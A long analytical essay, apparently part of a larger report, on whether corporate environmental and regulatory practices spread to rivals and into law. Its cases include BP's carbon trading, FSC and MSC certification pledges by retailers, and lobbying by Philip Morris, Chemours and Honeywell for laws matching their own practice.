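Shell left the Global Climate Coalition in 1997 or 1998. Ford announced its departure on 6 December 1999, becoming the first American company and the first board member to leave, as Bradsher (1999) reported in *Ford Announces Its Withdrawal From Global Climate Coalition*. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the electricity company Southern and General Motors had followed by mid-March 2000. That month the coalition restricted its membership to trade associations. It stopped work in the summer of 2001 and announced on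 29 January 2002 that it had disbanded.

Few of these companies seem to have changed their minds about policy. Ford still opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required industrialised countries to cut their emissions, and the Global Climate Coalition (1999) said after Ford's departure that their positions "remain identical". Texaco denied any fundamental disagreement with the coalition, according to Down To Earth's *One more down* (2000). Dunn wrote in *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out* that all five companies that left that winter appeared to be keeping their existing positions.

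BP's example is only one possible reason for the departures, most of which came more than three years after its own. Brulle also points to shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action. By then, the firms also no longer needed the coalition, because it had largely won. In July 1997, after BP had left, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. One coalition official told Brulle that many American firms thought the Senate would never ratify Kyoto and so turned their attention elsewhere.

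### A market inside the company

In a speech in Berlin later in 1997, Browne said BP would measure its emissions, let a few business units trade emission reductions with one another, and then set targets. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group that favoured market-based policies, agreed to help design the trading. In September 1998 BP set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010.

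Nicholls describes the scheme in *Oil firms learn trading lessons*. BP capped its total emissions of carbon dioxide and methane, and lowered the cap by 2 percent each year. It divided the cap among its business units according to their past emissions, but asked some for deeper cuts than others. Each unit received allowances for the amount it could emit. A refinery that could cut its emissions only at great expense could buy spare allowances from an oilfield that had cheaply fixed a leak, and the company as a whole would still meet its cap.

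Twelve units took part in a pilot in 1998 and 1999. BP extended the scheme to the whole company in January 2000, and 112 units were taking part by 2001. The average price of an allowance for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in methane, rose from $7.60 in 2000 to $36 in 2001 because managers expected a shortage that did not occur.

BP's units did not actually pay each other. The company worried that tax authorities would see payments between units in different countries as a way of shifting profits, so it kept only shadow accounts. Managers still had a reason to meet their emissions targets, because doing so counted towards their pay.

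In March 2002 Browne returned to Stanford to announce that BP had met its target eight years early and at no net cost. According to BP's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016), emissions had fallen from 95 million tonnes in 1998 to 81 million in 2001, compared with 90 million in 1990.

### Trading or fixing leaks

Browne (2004) wrote in *Beyond Kyoto* that most of the reduction came from eliminating leaks and other waste, and that this had added about $650 million to BP's value for shareholders. In *Carbon Dioxide Mitigation*, Thomas, a BP colleague, describes an offshore unit that discovered it was flaring more saleable gas than it had believed, and expected to avoid more than 2 million tonnes of emissions a year by capturing it. Another unit ran two generators instead of three, which saved $265,000 and 8,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Thomas adds that such projects had to compete with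 BP's other investments and earn a good return.

If the price of allowances had driven the cuts, they should have sped up in 2001, when the price more than quadrupled. But BP's figures in *Air emissions, by pollutant* show that methane emissions from its oil and gas fields fell by about 107,000 tonnes in 2000, equivalent to some 2.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the conversion rate then in use, and rose slightly in 2001. These figures can't establish whether the price drove the cuts, because they cover only one gas in one division and BP was buying and selling oilfields in these years, which may also have affected the totals.

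In the only independent study, *BP's emissions trading system*, Victor and House (2006) interviewed managers and traders and also concluded that the scheme mainly made people aware of cuts that would save money. They compare it to a market with a safety valve, because senior managers let trading continue only until it cost more than the company would tolerate. BP's climate change manager, Mark Akhurst, told Nicholls that the company would not have met its target as quickly without trading. Both views can be right, since an emissions target gave managers a reason to look for leaks they had previously ignored. But BP's cuts, like Dow's at Midland, largely paid for themselves.

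### Shell followed and Exxon did not

Shell's climate measures most closely resembled BP's, though Shell may not have been copying them. It started a trading scheme in January 2000 and aimed for the same 10 percent cut by 2002, eight years before BP's deadline. But the scheme was voluntary and covered only about 30 percent of Shell's emissions. Shell's climate chief, David Hone, compared it to playing with "Monopoly money". Shell also faced the same European campaigners as BP, so the two companies may have been responding to the same pressure. According to Grist, the campaigners protested at Shell's shareholders' meeting on 14 May 1997, five days before Browne's speech.

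Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, had sat on the coalition's board since 1989. In October 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, urged Asian governments at a conference in Beijing to resist climate policies that could "strangle economic growth". The coalition and its allies spent about $13 million on advertising against the Kyoto treaty. In April 1998 the *New York Times* revealed an internal memo from the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association in which Exxon was prominent. Its writers thought they might never declare victory unless climate change became a "non-issue".

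Exxon's language did soften around the end of 1998, according to van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies (2001) in *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?*. By 1999 an Exxon scientist, Brian Flannery, was calling climate change "a legitimate concern", close to what Browne had said two years earlier, but the company still opposed any mandatory limit. Flannery told van den Hove and colleagues that BP and Shell were acting mainly for political reasons, and if Exxon's managers believed that, they had little to learn from BP's example.

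### British and European carbon trading

Britain opened a voluntary emissions market in 2002, and the European Union began a compulsory one in 2005. BP joined the British market at the start and sold 1,000 credits to Imerys, a minerals company, in one of the first trades. According to a Stanford summary of the research on *BP's emissions trading system*, governments and companies considering emissions trading often pointed to BP's scheme as "a guiding star".

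That is evidence of reputation, not of influence on any particular rule. Neither the summary nor Nicholls names an official who adopted a feature of the British or European system because of BP. The evidence for Shell is a little more concrete. Hone said that Shell's scheme had given it "a seat at the table" in Britain and Europe, though he was describing his own company's importance. One of Shell's traders was due to chair a committee advising the British government on how to fit the two systems together. Nicholls also reports that environmentalists used Shell's support for compulsory trading in the debate over the European law.

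Governments could have got the idea of emissions trading without either company. The United States already had a market in sulphur dioxide allowances, and Browne said in 1997 that BP was helping to develop a greenhouse gas market modelled on it. Negotiators at Kyoto adopted emissions trading that December, before BP's pilot began. The European system required real payments and imposed penalties, which BP's scheme lacked. BP could show officials that a large company was able to measure and trade its emissions, but not how companies would respond to a real carbon price.

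BP may also have stood to gain from such a price. Natural gas made up more than 40 percent of its production in 2002, and Browne was publicly recommending that power stations switch from coal to gas. A limit on carbon would have raised costs more for coal producers than for gas producers, so supporting one was partly a way to raise rivals' costs. This may help explain why BP could leave a coalition in which coal producers and their customers were so prominent.

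### What happened to the product

BP planned to sell more oil and gas throughout. When Browne announced in 2002 that the company had met its target, he also said that output would grow by about 5.5 percent a year until 2005. He warned that without further action, operating emissions would rise from 80 million tonnes to 130 million by 2012 (BP, *Speech by Chief Executive*, 2002). He promised to hold net emissions at their new level, but BP expected to achieve about half of this through credits for selling cleaner products.

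An analyst quoted by CNN Money (2004) expected BP's output to grow by about 7 percent a year, compared with at most 4 percent for ExxonMobil, ChevronTexaco and Total. The Independent's *Green image dented by rise in emissions* reported that BP's emissions rose by 1.7 million tonnes in 2004. The company retired its target in 2008.

BP spent far less on alternative energy than on oil and gas. In 2005 it announced that it would invest $8 billion in alternative energy over ten years, an average of $800 million a year, when its total investment was well over $10 billion a year. BP had been one of the world's largest makers of solar panels, but it closed its solar business in 2011, saying it could not make money from it. In July 2025 it agreed to sell its American onshore wind farms.

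BP made its first large promise to produce less oil and gas in August 2020, under a new chief executive, Bernard Looney. It said it would cut production by 40 percent between 2019 and 2030, from about 2.6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million, and raise low-carbon investment to about $5 billion a year. ExxonMobil and Chevron made no such promise. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and oil company profits, BP reduced the planned cut to 25 percent.

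In February 2025 BP dropped the cut altogether and planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, about the same as in 2024 or slightly more. It raised planned oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and reduced low-carbon investment to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Elliott Management, an investment fund known for pressing companies to raise returns, had recently bought a stake in BP. In January 2026 BP warned that it would write down the value of its businesses by $4 billion to $5 billion, mostly in low-carbon energy. In April Meg O'Neill, who had run the Australian oil and gas company Woodside, became chief executive.

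### Why the words spread further

Other oil companies could copy much of what BP did in the 1990s at little or no cost. Leaving the coalition saved the membership fee and ended an embarrassing association. A company could accept the science without selling less oil, and finding leaks made money. Supporting a carbon market cost little until governments imposed one, and it gave a company some say in how the market would work.

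Cutting production was different, because BP had nothing as profitable to sell instead. DuPont could expect its CFC customers to buy its replacements, but motorists could not use BP's solar panels in place of petrol. Browne said in 1997 that even for electricity, the best solar technology cost about twice as much as conventional sources at peak demand. If BP pumped less oil, its customers could buy from another producer, and no law stopped that producer from pumping more. Higher oil prices made the 2020 promise more expensive to keep and gave BP's rivals more reason to take any sales it gave up.

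## Retailers' sourcing pledges and the certification of timber and fish

Unlike BP, which had no ready substitute for oil, a shop that gives up badly logged timber can sell well-logged timber instead, provided it can tell the two apart. This is difficult because a retailer can't inspect forests in dozens of countries, and its suppliers have a strong incentive to call their wood sustainable. In the usual account of how such a pledge becomes a standard, a large retailer promises to stock only approved goods, suppliers need proof that theirs qualify, and somebody founds a certifier to provide it. The history of fish labels fits this account fairly well, but the plan for a timber certifier came before the pledge.

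### B&Q and the Forest Stewardship Council

In 1987 the campaign group Friends of the Earth named B&Q, Britain's largest chain of do-it-yourself shops, among the companies "contributing to the destruction of tropical rainforests", according to *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005), a memoir by the first director of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). A few years later a journalist asked B&Q how much tropical timber it stocked, and its managers did not know. The company hired an environmental consultant, Alan Knight, and gave him £500,000 a year. The Independent's *B&Q goes to root of its problems* reports that he traced its timber to 115 suppliers and 45 countries, and that 90 percent of the suppliers could not say where their wood came from. B&Q's products nevertheless carried more than 25 different labels meant to assure customers that the forests were well managed, but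 Knight (2002), in *Selling wood, not forests*, wrote that the labels gave no such assurance.

B&Q launched a timber-buying policy in August 1991. That autumn, while protesters picketed its stores, it said it would stop selling unsustainable timber from 1995. Earth First! Action Update's *B&Quit!* (1991) pointed out that this was simply the deadline the conservation organisation WWF had suggested.

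By then others had been working on certification for three years. In 1988 Friends of the Earth drafted a proposal for labelling timber from well-managed forests, and the British government took it to the International Tropical Timber Organization, a body of producing and consuming countries. Malaysia led the opposition, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation removed every mention of certification and labelling from the proposal's objectives. Synnott writes that supporters then decided they would have to do it themselves. The sociologist Tim Bartley similarly argues that private certification in general grew partly because trade diplomacy had blocked public rules. Austria, for example, passed a law in 1992 requiring labels on tropical timber, withdrew it after producing countries objected, and gave some of the money to the FSC.

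Hubert Kwisthout, who ran a small timber-trading company, proposed an independent international monitoring agency in 1990. In October of that year the Rainforest Alliance, a New York campaign group, announced the first certification of a forest by an outside body. A group of North American woodworkers took up Kwisthout's idea in November. In April 1991 B&Q and WWF's British branch paid him to develop his plan. Knight joined the FSC's interim board in 1992, and the organisation held its founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993.

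B&Q therefore helped to found the FSC, but the idea did not come from its pledge, and the woodworkers and WWF would probably have gone ahead without it. Its main contribution was demand. In August 1991 a Bolivian logger told Synnott how bitterly he opposed certification. That encounter and B&Q's announcement two weeks later convinced Synnott that the scheme could have real power.

The European Parliament began debating limits on tropical timber in 1990, and several conservation groups were promoting boycotts. Synnott believes that everyone at the FSC's first planning meeting saw certification as preferable to bans, although the minutes don't mention this. For the timber traders present, certification was partly a way to prevent a law that could have closed their market.

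B&Q said it had met its 1995 deadline. But the FSC did not sign its first contracts with certifiers until February 1996, so B&Q's claim that all its timber came from well-managed forests rested largely on its own checks. The company missed its stricter target of having all its timber approved by independent certifiers by 1999. About two years after that deadline, the trade journal TTJ reported that 70 percent of the relevant stock had FSC certification, 20 percent met a Finnish national standard and 10 percent was "work in progress".

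B&Q took another decade to bring the last tenth of its timber up to standard. In February 2011 it announced that all its timber came from proven well-managed forests or recycled sources, up from just over 90 percent the year before, according to Insight DIY's *B&Q becomes first retailer to source 100% responsibly sourced wood*. It was the first large British retailer to do this, so none of its direct competitors had fully reached that level in twenty years. Cost can hardly explain their delay, since Knight estimated that the policy added 10p to the cost of a door that sold for £50 to £75, or at most 0.2 percent of the price.

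### How certification works

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes a standard, and separate auditing companies check forests against it. Another body accredits the auditors, which means it checks whether they are competent. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which Unilever and WWF later modelled on the FSC, works the same way.

The FSC's standard covers legal compliance, the rights of indigenous peoples and workers, environmental damage, management plans and monitoring. National groups adapt it to local forests. The MSC's standard has three principles, set out in Unilever's *Fishing for the future II* (2003). A fishery must not deplete the stock, it must preserve the ecosystem the stock depends on, and it must have an effective management system that complies with the law.

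A fishery that wants the MSC label first hires an auditor for a confidential pre-assessment, so no one else learns if it would fail. If it goes ahead, a team of experts scores it and publishes a draft report, other scientists review the draft, and opponents can object before the final decision. The auditor returns every year and repeats the full assessment every five years. The process is slow. New Zealand's hoki fishery needed a year, and Alaska's pollock fishery, which entered assessment in 2001, had only reached the draft report by September 2003.

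Auditors check each company that owns certified wood or fish on its way to the shop, such as a sawmill, a processor or a wholesaler, to see that it keeps certified material separate or accounts for the volumes it buys and sells. This is called the chain of custody, and a product loses the label if even one company in the middle is uncertified. Preferred by Nature reports that Synnott, more than thirty years after the FSC's founding, is worried about this part of the system.

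The retailer that made the pledge pays little of the cost of certification. The forest owner or fishery pays for its own assessment, each company in the supply chain pays for its own audit, and brands pay a fee to use the logo. Suppliers recover the money only if certified goods sell for more or certification helps them keep buyers they would otherwise lose. This arrangement also makes auditors depend on the businesses they judge, which can choose a more lenient auditor next time.

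### Home Depot's promise

Protesters had to push harder in the United States. Home Depot, the world's largest timber retailer, had already broken one promise to stop selling wood from old-growth forests, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*. Campaigners hung a banner on Home Depot's headquarters in August 1998 and demonstrated at more than 150 stores in March 1999 (dates from Multinational Monitor). That May, a shareholder resolution won 11 percent of the vote, according to Trillium Asset Management, which co-filed it.

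On 26 August 1999 Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised that by the end of 2002 the company would "eliminate from our stores wood from endangered areas" and give preference to certified wood. He said the company would absorb any extra cost. The statement did not name the FSC, but BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* notes that Blank's description of acceptable certification pointed to the FSC's standard.

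Nobody could check whether Home Depot kept this promise, because the company never defined an endangered area. The NRDC later found the same wording still in the company's policy, and a statement on the company's website that there was "limited scientific consensus" on which regions were endangered. Home Depot also set no numerical target for its "preference" for certified wood.

Home Depot's pledge was vague, but Jarvis, the manager responsible for the policy, wrote that the challenge was to get others in the industry "to follow our lead". Lowe's, Home Depot's largest rival, adopted a similar policy a year later. Even without Home Depot's example, Lowe's had good reason to do so, because it had just seen what campaigners could do to a hardware chain that refused.

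### Unilever, Walmart and the Marine Stewardship Council

Unilever, which owned the Birds Eye and Iglo brands of frozen fish, had a more direct interest in restraint than any timber retailer. The catch of the ten main whitefish species had almost halved in 15 years, and the cod fishery off Newfoundland had collapsed. In 1996 the company promised to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005 and joined WWF in planning the MSC, which became independent of both in 1999. Unilever and WWF predicted in their plan, reproduced in ICSF's *Marine Stewardship Council*, that "where industry and the market lead, governments will likely follow."

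Unilever graded fisheries itself because it could not wait for the new label. It gave each a red, yellow or green mark for research, quotas, regulation, enforcement and long-term planning, and stopped buying from any that scored red on all five. At the end of 2002 it judged more than a third of its fish sustainable, but only 5 percent had MSC certification. It missed the 2005 target, reporting that year that 56 percent of its fish in Europe came from sustainable sources. It was also about to sell most of its European frozen-food business, which was the main business the pledge covered.

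In its 2005 report, Unilever said it was contributing to the thinking on environmental targets at Walmart, a much larger buyer, including a move to fish certified by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). In January 2006 the MSC welcomed Walmart's decision to buy all its wild-caught fresh and frozen fish for North America from fisheries that met the MSC standard (*Wal-Mart Sets 100% Sustainable Fish Target for North America*, 2006). Unilever's report is unusually good evidence that one company's practice spread to another, though it is Unilever's own account, and Walmart was its customer rather than its competitor.

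Walmart promised that all its wild fish would have MSC certification by 2011. Walmart's *Global Agriculture and Food* says that 49 percent of its fresh and frozen seafood was certified by January 2009, including farmed fish certified under a separate scheme. In 2011 the company stopped requiring MSC certification and began to also accept equivalent labels, fisheries still under assessment, and fisheries with a credible improvement project. In August 2012 it reported that 98.6 percent of its seafood was certified or had a written plan for certification, and in 2013 it declared the goal met.

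Suppliers had forced part of this change. Alaska's seafood industry had begun moving from the MSC to its own standard, and in September 2013 a Senate subcommittee called Walmart to explain its policy. Rice (2013), in *Testimony of Jeffrey Rice*, assured the senators that Walmart would keep buying Alaskan fish and believed there "can and should be multiple standards". Walmart, though the world's largest retailer, could not impose a single label on a supplier that it needed and that had political support in Congress.

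Other retailers followed. Walmart's British chain, ASDA, made the same promise, but it was obeying its parent company. The Netherlands is a better example of imitation. In 2007 all Dutch retailers pledged to sell only fish certified by the Marine Stewardship Council, according to the council's *Our history*. When retailers pledge jointly, none has to fear that a competitor will undercut it for moving first.

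### Rival labels

BuildingGreen's *Alternative Forestry Certifications Challenge the FSC* (2000) reports that some industry groups found the FSC's environmental standards and paperwork too burdensome and set up their own certification schemes. In the mid-1990s the main American trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, whose members at first reported on their own compliance without outside audits. In 1999 European forest owners founded a scheme now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises national standards, including the Sustainable Forestry Initiative's since 2005.

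Competition between labels could weaken standards, since a forest owner can choose the easiest, or strengthen them if buyers refuse the weak ones. Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom studied this competition in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden for their 2004 book *Governing Through Markets* and found both effects. The industry schemes added outside audits, labels and more independent boards. The FSC made concessions to large producers, such as allowing its logo on products that mix certified and uncertified wood. Companies that exported to markets with active campaigners were more willing to accept the FSC than those that sold at home.

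Governments also put pressure on the weaker schemes as buyers of timber. In 2004 the British government's advisers accepted FSC certification as sufficient evidence that timber was sustainable, but PEFC certification only as evidence that it was legal. PEFC changed its rules, and the next year the government accepted its certification as evidence of sustainability too.

The retailers also accepted labels other than the strictest one. In 2002 Knight still considered the FSC the best scheme, but he thought competition might keep bureaucracy down, and he predicted that PEFC would serve "less sensitive markets". When B&Q reached 100 percent in 2011, it counted timber certified under either scheme. A retailer that makes a strict pledge needs a large supply of certified goods, so it soon has reason to favor a broader definition of what counts. Walmart's experience with fish was much the same.

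### How far the labels have spread and what they change

In the mid-2020s the FSC's certificates covered roughly 160 million hectares, about 4 percent of the world's forest. PEFC covered considerably more, and many forests held both certificates. The political scientist Lars Gulbrandsen has pointed out that most certified forest is in temperate and northern countries, although alarm about tropical forests started the movement. About a fifth of the world's wild marine catch came from fisheries in the MSC's programme, which aimed for more than a third by 2030 (Sustain's *Happy 20th birthday, MSC*).

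These figures don't show whether certification changed what happens in a forest. Owners who already manage their land well can qualify most cheaply, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests would overstate the effect of certification. The better studies match each certified forest with an uncertified one that is similar in features such as location, slope and earlier clearing, then compare how the two changed.

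In a 2018 study of Mexico, Allen Blackman and two colleagues detected no effect of FSC certification on deforestation, though they could not rule one out. Daniela Miteva and colleagues reported more favourable results for Indonesian Borneo in 2015. In villages near certified logging concessions, deforestation between 2000 and 2008 was 5 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison villages, and air pollution was 31 percent less common. But certified logging also left more gaps inside the remaining forest.

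Deforestation may be the wrong thing to measure, since certified companies mostly cut selected trees and do not clear the land. In a 2024 study, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues instead measured wildlife at 474 camera locations in 14 logging concessions, half of them FSC-certified, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. Mammals heavier than 100 kilograms appeared on camera 2.7 times as often in the certified concessions. A plausible reason is that the FSC requires companies to control hunting, for instance by closing old logging roads. However, the study compared concessions at one time, so some of the difference may have existed before certification.

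Evidence on fish has the same weakness. In 2012, Nicolás Gutiérrez and colleagues found that 74 percent of MSC-certified stocks were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44 percent of uncertified ones. Also in 2012, Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss used stricter definitions, which the MSC disputed, and found that 31 percent of the certified stocks with adequate data were overfished and still being fished too hard. Even the favourable result shows mainly that the label identifies healthy stocks. Unilever encouraged a fishery to apply for certification only after it had scored green on every test, and the company's brochure describes Alaskan pollock, the largest whitefish fishery in the world, as "generally considered well managed" before certification.

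Certification has sometimes changed practice. WWF's Scott Burns said that New Zealand's hoki fishery took steps it would not have taken without the MSC, although he wanted it to move faster. The fishery's chief executive said that certification had brought better prices. European buyers had asked for the label, which gave the fishery a reason to improve, so in this case a pledge made in Europe changed practice in New Zealand.

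### Laws against illegal timber and deforestation

Governments eventually regulated the timber trade, but they did not require FSC certification or anything like it. In 2008 Congress amended the Lacey Act, an old law against wildlife trafficking, to cover timber and other plant products. The amendment made it a crime to import wood cut in violation of the laws of its country of origin, and it required importers to declare the species and the country of harvest. Because the test is legality, wood from a badly managed forest can comply, and a certificate does not protect an importer whose timber turns out to be stolen.

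The European Union took a similar approach in its Timber Regulation, adopted in 2010 and applied from March 2013. The regulation banned illegal timber and required the company that first sold timber in Europe to carry out due diligence by collecting information about its origin, judging the risk that it was illegal and reducing that risk. Companies could use certification as evidence, but it did not exempt them. B&Q called the coming law "much welcomed" in its TTJ account of its 2011 milestone.

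A WWF-UK scorecard (2016) suggests that the voluntary example had achieved little where the law didn't apply. Construction companies scored best on their timber policies. Many publishers, musical instrument makers and retailers, especially of furniture, fell into the lowest categories, and all of them sold products that the regulation did not cover. Many companies seemed unaware of the issue 25 years after B&Q's pledge. The comparison can't prove that the law caused the difference, because builders also have government customers who ask for certified wood.

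The fish trade followed the same pattern. Since 2010 the European Union has required a catch certificate for most imported wild fish. The certificate shows that the catch was legal, and it is validated by the government of the country where the boat is registered, with no official role for the MSC.

The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation replaces the Timber Regulation and covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. It bans products from land deforested after the end of 2020, even if local law allowed the clearing. Importers must supply the coordinates of the plot where the goods were produced. This resembles a chain of custody, and companies with certified suppliers may find the records easier to assemble. But officials can compare coordinates with satellite images, which they could not do with a label. Certification still does not replace the importer's own duty to check.

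The EU deforestation law is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026, after what Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, calls a series of lengthy postponements. Most small companies have until 30 June 2027, according to Mercer (2026), in *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*. SCS Global Services' *EUDR 2026* (2026) reports that a European Commission review in May kept the December date and estimated a 75 percent fall in compliance costs. SCS drafted one of the first forest certification systems in 1991 and now also advises companies on the law, which does not accept a certificate as sufficient proof of compliance.

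## The lobbying record of firms that sought laws matching their own practice

Some firms ask for a law instead of waiting for one to follow their example. They can gain an advantage if the law costs their rivals much more than it costs them, as the two-firm example showed. Opponents call this regulatory capture, a charge that AI companies now face too. Three American laws that large companies supported can help test that charge: the toy safety law of 2008, the tobacco law of 2009 and the 2020 law on HFC coolants. The relevant questions for each are whether the company already met the rule, whether its rivals' costs rose more than its own, and whether the public benefited anyway.

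### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

When the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies in March 2000. Within months, Philip Morris said publicly that it wanted FDA regulation.

The company had begun to change its mind earlier. In 1998 one of its lawyers, Mark Berlind, wrote a confidential paper on the subject. According to a summary by Landman, a critic of the industry, Berlind feared that requiring cigarettes to be safe and effective, the FDA's usual test for drugs and medical devices, could lead to "a new Prohibition". He recommended supporting a narrower law, under which the government would check that manufacturers did not add to the inherent risks of smoking and would leave informed adults free to take those risks.

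McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, based on about 3,000 internal documents that became public through litigation, concludes that the company sought regulation mainly to repair its image. In March 2001 a senior executive told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris look like a normal, legitimate corporation. In a company poll, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported regulation. Executives also thought that some law was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder one than a later Democratic Congress. In public the company talked about stability and predictability, partly because its focus groups found business motives more believable than moral ones.

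Philip Morris made more specific demands in private. It wanted text-only warnings covering a quarter of the pack, wanted to keep the word "light", and opposed letting the FDA eliminate nicotine. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have removed the industry's protection from some state lawsuits, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill". The company hid its support for two other bills. One of its lawyers told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition made the effort look less friendly to tobacco.

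Little of this is about raising rivals' costs. McDaniel and Malone searched for terms such as "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment", which may have turned up more papers about image than about market share. Philip Morris also knew by then that outsiders would read its files. But image, lawsuits and the fear of a harsher law are enough to explain what it did. The company was forestalling a strict law with a mild one instead of with voluntary restraint.

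The evidence on rivals' costs comes from the law itself, which Congress passed in June 2009. *Substantial Equivalence*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the law's central compromise. Products already on the market as of 15 February 2007 could stay. Companies could sell a newer product only if it was "appropriate for the protection of public health", a standard that is hard for a cigarette to meet, or if they showed that it was substantially equivalent to an old one.

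These rules suited Philip Morris, which had the most to protect. It held about 51 percent of the American market, while Reynolds, its nearest competitor, held about 28 percent (Higgins, 2009, *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*). A Reynolds spokeswoman told Higgins that existing trends tend to continue when companies can't easily reach customers. Some called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" (Oneindia, 2007). Many small manufacturers also opposed it, fearing that Philip Morris could absorb the cost of new rules more easily (The Washington Times, 2009). Congress tried to address that concern by creating a category of small manufacturers that would get FDA help, and it divided the fee that pays for regulation according to market share.

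Philip Morris already followed some of the 2009 law's marketing limits, but so did its main rivals, since they had all accepted them in a 1998 settlement with the states. The law went well beyond what the company had asked for in 2001. It required large pictorial warnings, banned most uses of "light", and brought into force the 1996 limits on marketing to young people that Philip Morris had sued to stop. McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company endorsed a similar bill in 2004 knowing it would fail. That explanation is less convincing for 2009, when the company was still lobbying for the bill after the House had passed it and the Senate was close to doing so.

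### What happened to cigarette sales

Later market shares only partly fit the rivals' prediction that the law would freeze the market. Marlboro's share of retail cigarette sales held nearly steady, at 41.8 percent in 2009 and 40.5 percent in 2025, according to annual reports from Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA. But the combined share of all Philip Morris USA brands fell from about half to 45.2 percent. The company might have lost more without the law.

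The approval process held back new cigarettes. GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013), an audit by Congress's investigators, found that manufacturers had submitted 3,788 claims of substantial equivalence by January 2013. By late June the FDA had made final decisions on six. Companies could keep selling the products in 3,165 of these submissions while they waited, because they had filed before a deadline in March 2011. The other 623 covered products they could not sell without a favourable decision. In 2018 the FDA decided to leave thousands of the earlier products on the market without review. Myers, who ran the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, expressed dismay in *FDA Decision to Leave Thousands of Tobacco Products on Market without Review* (2018). Reynolds and other companies with established brands benefited.

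Philip Morris's most damaging competition came from companies that ignored the law. Its parent company, Altria, attributes part of the 2025 fall in its cigarette sales to flavoured disposable vapes, most of which it believes never went through FDA review. Altria now complains that the FDA enforces the rules too weakly. In the worked example, the leader gained nothing from the law if a rival could break it unnoticed.

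The public benefited from the law, though less than the law's text provided for. The FDA gained new powers, including the power to reduce nicotine, and most flavoured cigarettes became illegal, but menthol stayed legal. An appeals court struck down the first pictorial warnings in 2012, and cigarette companies were still delaying their replacements in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 11 percent in 2023. However, smoking was already falling before the law, and a large federal tax increase took effect in spring 2009, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

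### DuPont, Chemours, Honeywell and HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont and Honeywell developed HFOs, which break down much faster in the air. DuPont then backed a phase-out of HFCs, as it had eventually done with CFCs. The commercial logic was the same both times. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

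In 2015, the EPA barred certain HFCs from uses such as new supermarket refrigerators and, from the 2021 model year, new cars. Two HFC producers, Mexichem and Arkema, challenged the rule in court. Two others, Honeywell and Chemours, the coolant business DuPont spun off in 2015, joined the case on the EPA's side. In August 2017, the court ruled that the EPA could not use a law about ozone to make manufacturers replace HFCs, which don't harm ozone. Honeywell and Chemours asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision, but in 2018 it declined to hear the case.

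The lawsuit by Chemours and Honeywell is better evidence that they wanted regulation than a press statement would be. They spent money to preserve a binding rule after a new administration had lost interest in it, which a firm trying to prevent regulation would not do. The lawsuit also shows how the costs were distributed, since the producers on the two sides had different amounts to gain from HFOs. Chemours and Honeywell had prepared for the rule by investing in replacements, but they still sold HFCs, so they were not asking competitors to match a sacrifice they had already made.

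Chemours also wanted protection from cheaper replacements. In May 2017 its chief executive met Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA. In its letter requesting the meeting, described in The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA* (2018), the company asked the agency to help protect its investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. It conceded that "natural" refrigerants such as propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide might be preferable for some uses, but warned of poor energy performance, higher operating costs and "severe safety risks".

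The Intercept calls these warnings largely incorrect. Natural refrigerants are unpatented and always cost less than HFOs, although some of the equipment that uses them costs more. The global warming potential of these refrigerants, which compares the heat a gas traps with that of carbon dioxide, is between zero and four. The HFO used in cars also has a value of four, but Chemours sold blends of HFOs and HFCs with values of 573 and 1,282. The company had a better argument on safety than The Intercept acknowledges, because propane burns much more readily than the HFO used in cars. However, that risk justifies limiting how much propane a machine may contain rather than favouring HFOs everywhere. In 2018 the EPA made it easier to use propane and isobutane in household refrigerators, so Chemours did not get all the protection it wanted.

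In December 2020 Congress gave the EPA the authority that the court had said it lacked. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036. Environmental groups, chemical companies and air conditioner makers all supported it. The EPA gave most of the allowances for the remaining HFCs to existing producers and importers for free, based on their past volumes, and newcomers had to compete for a small reserve. Large producers could therefore profit from scarcity, as they had during the CFC phase-out.

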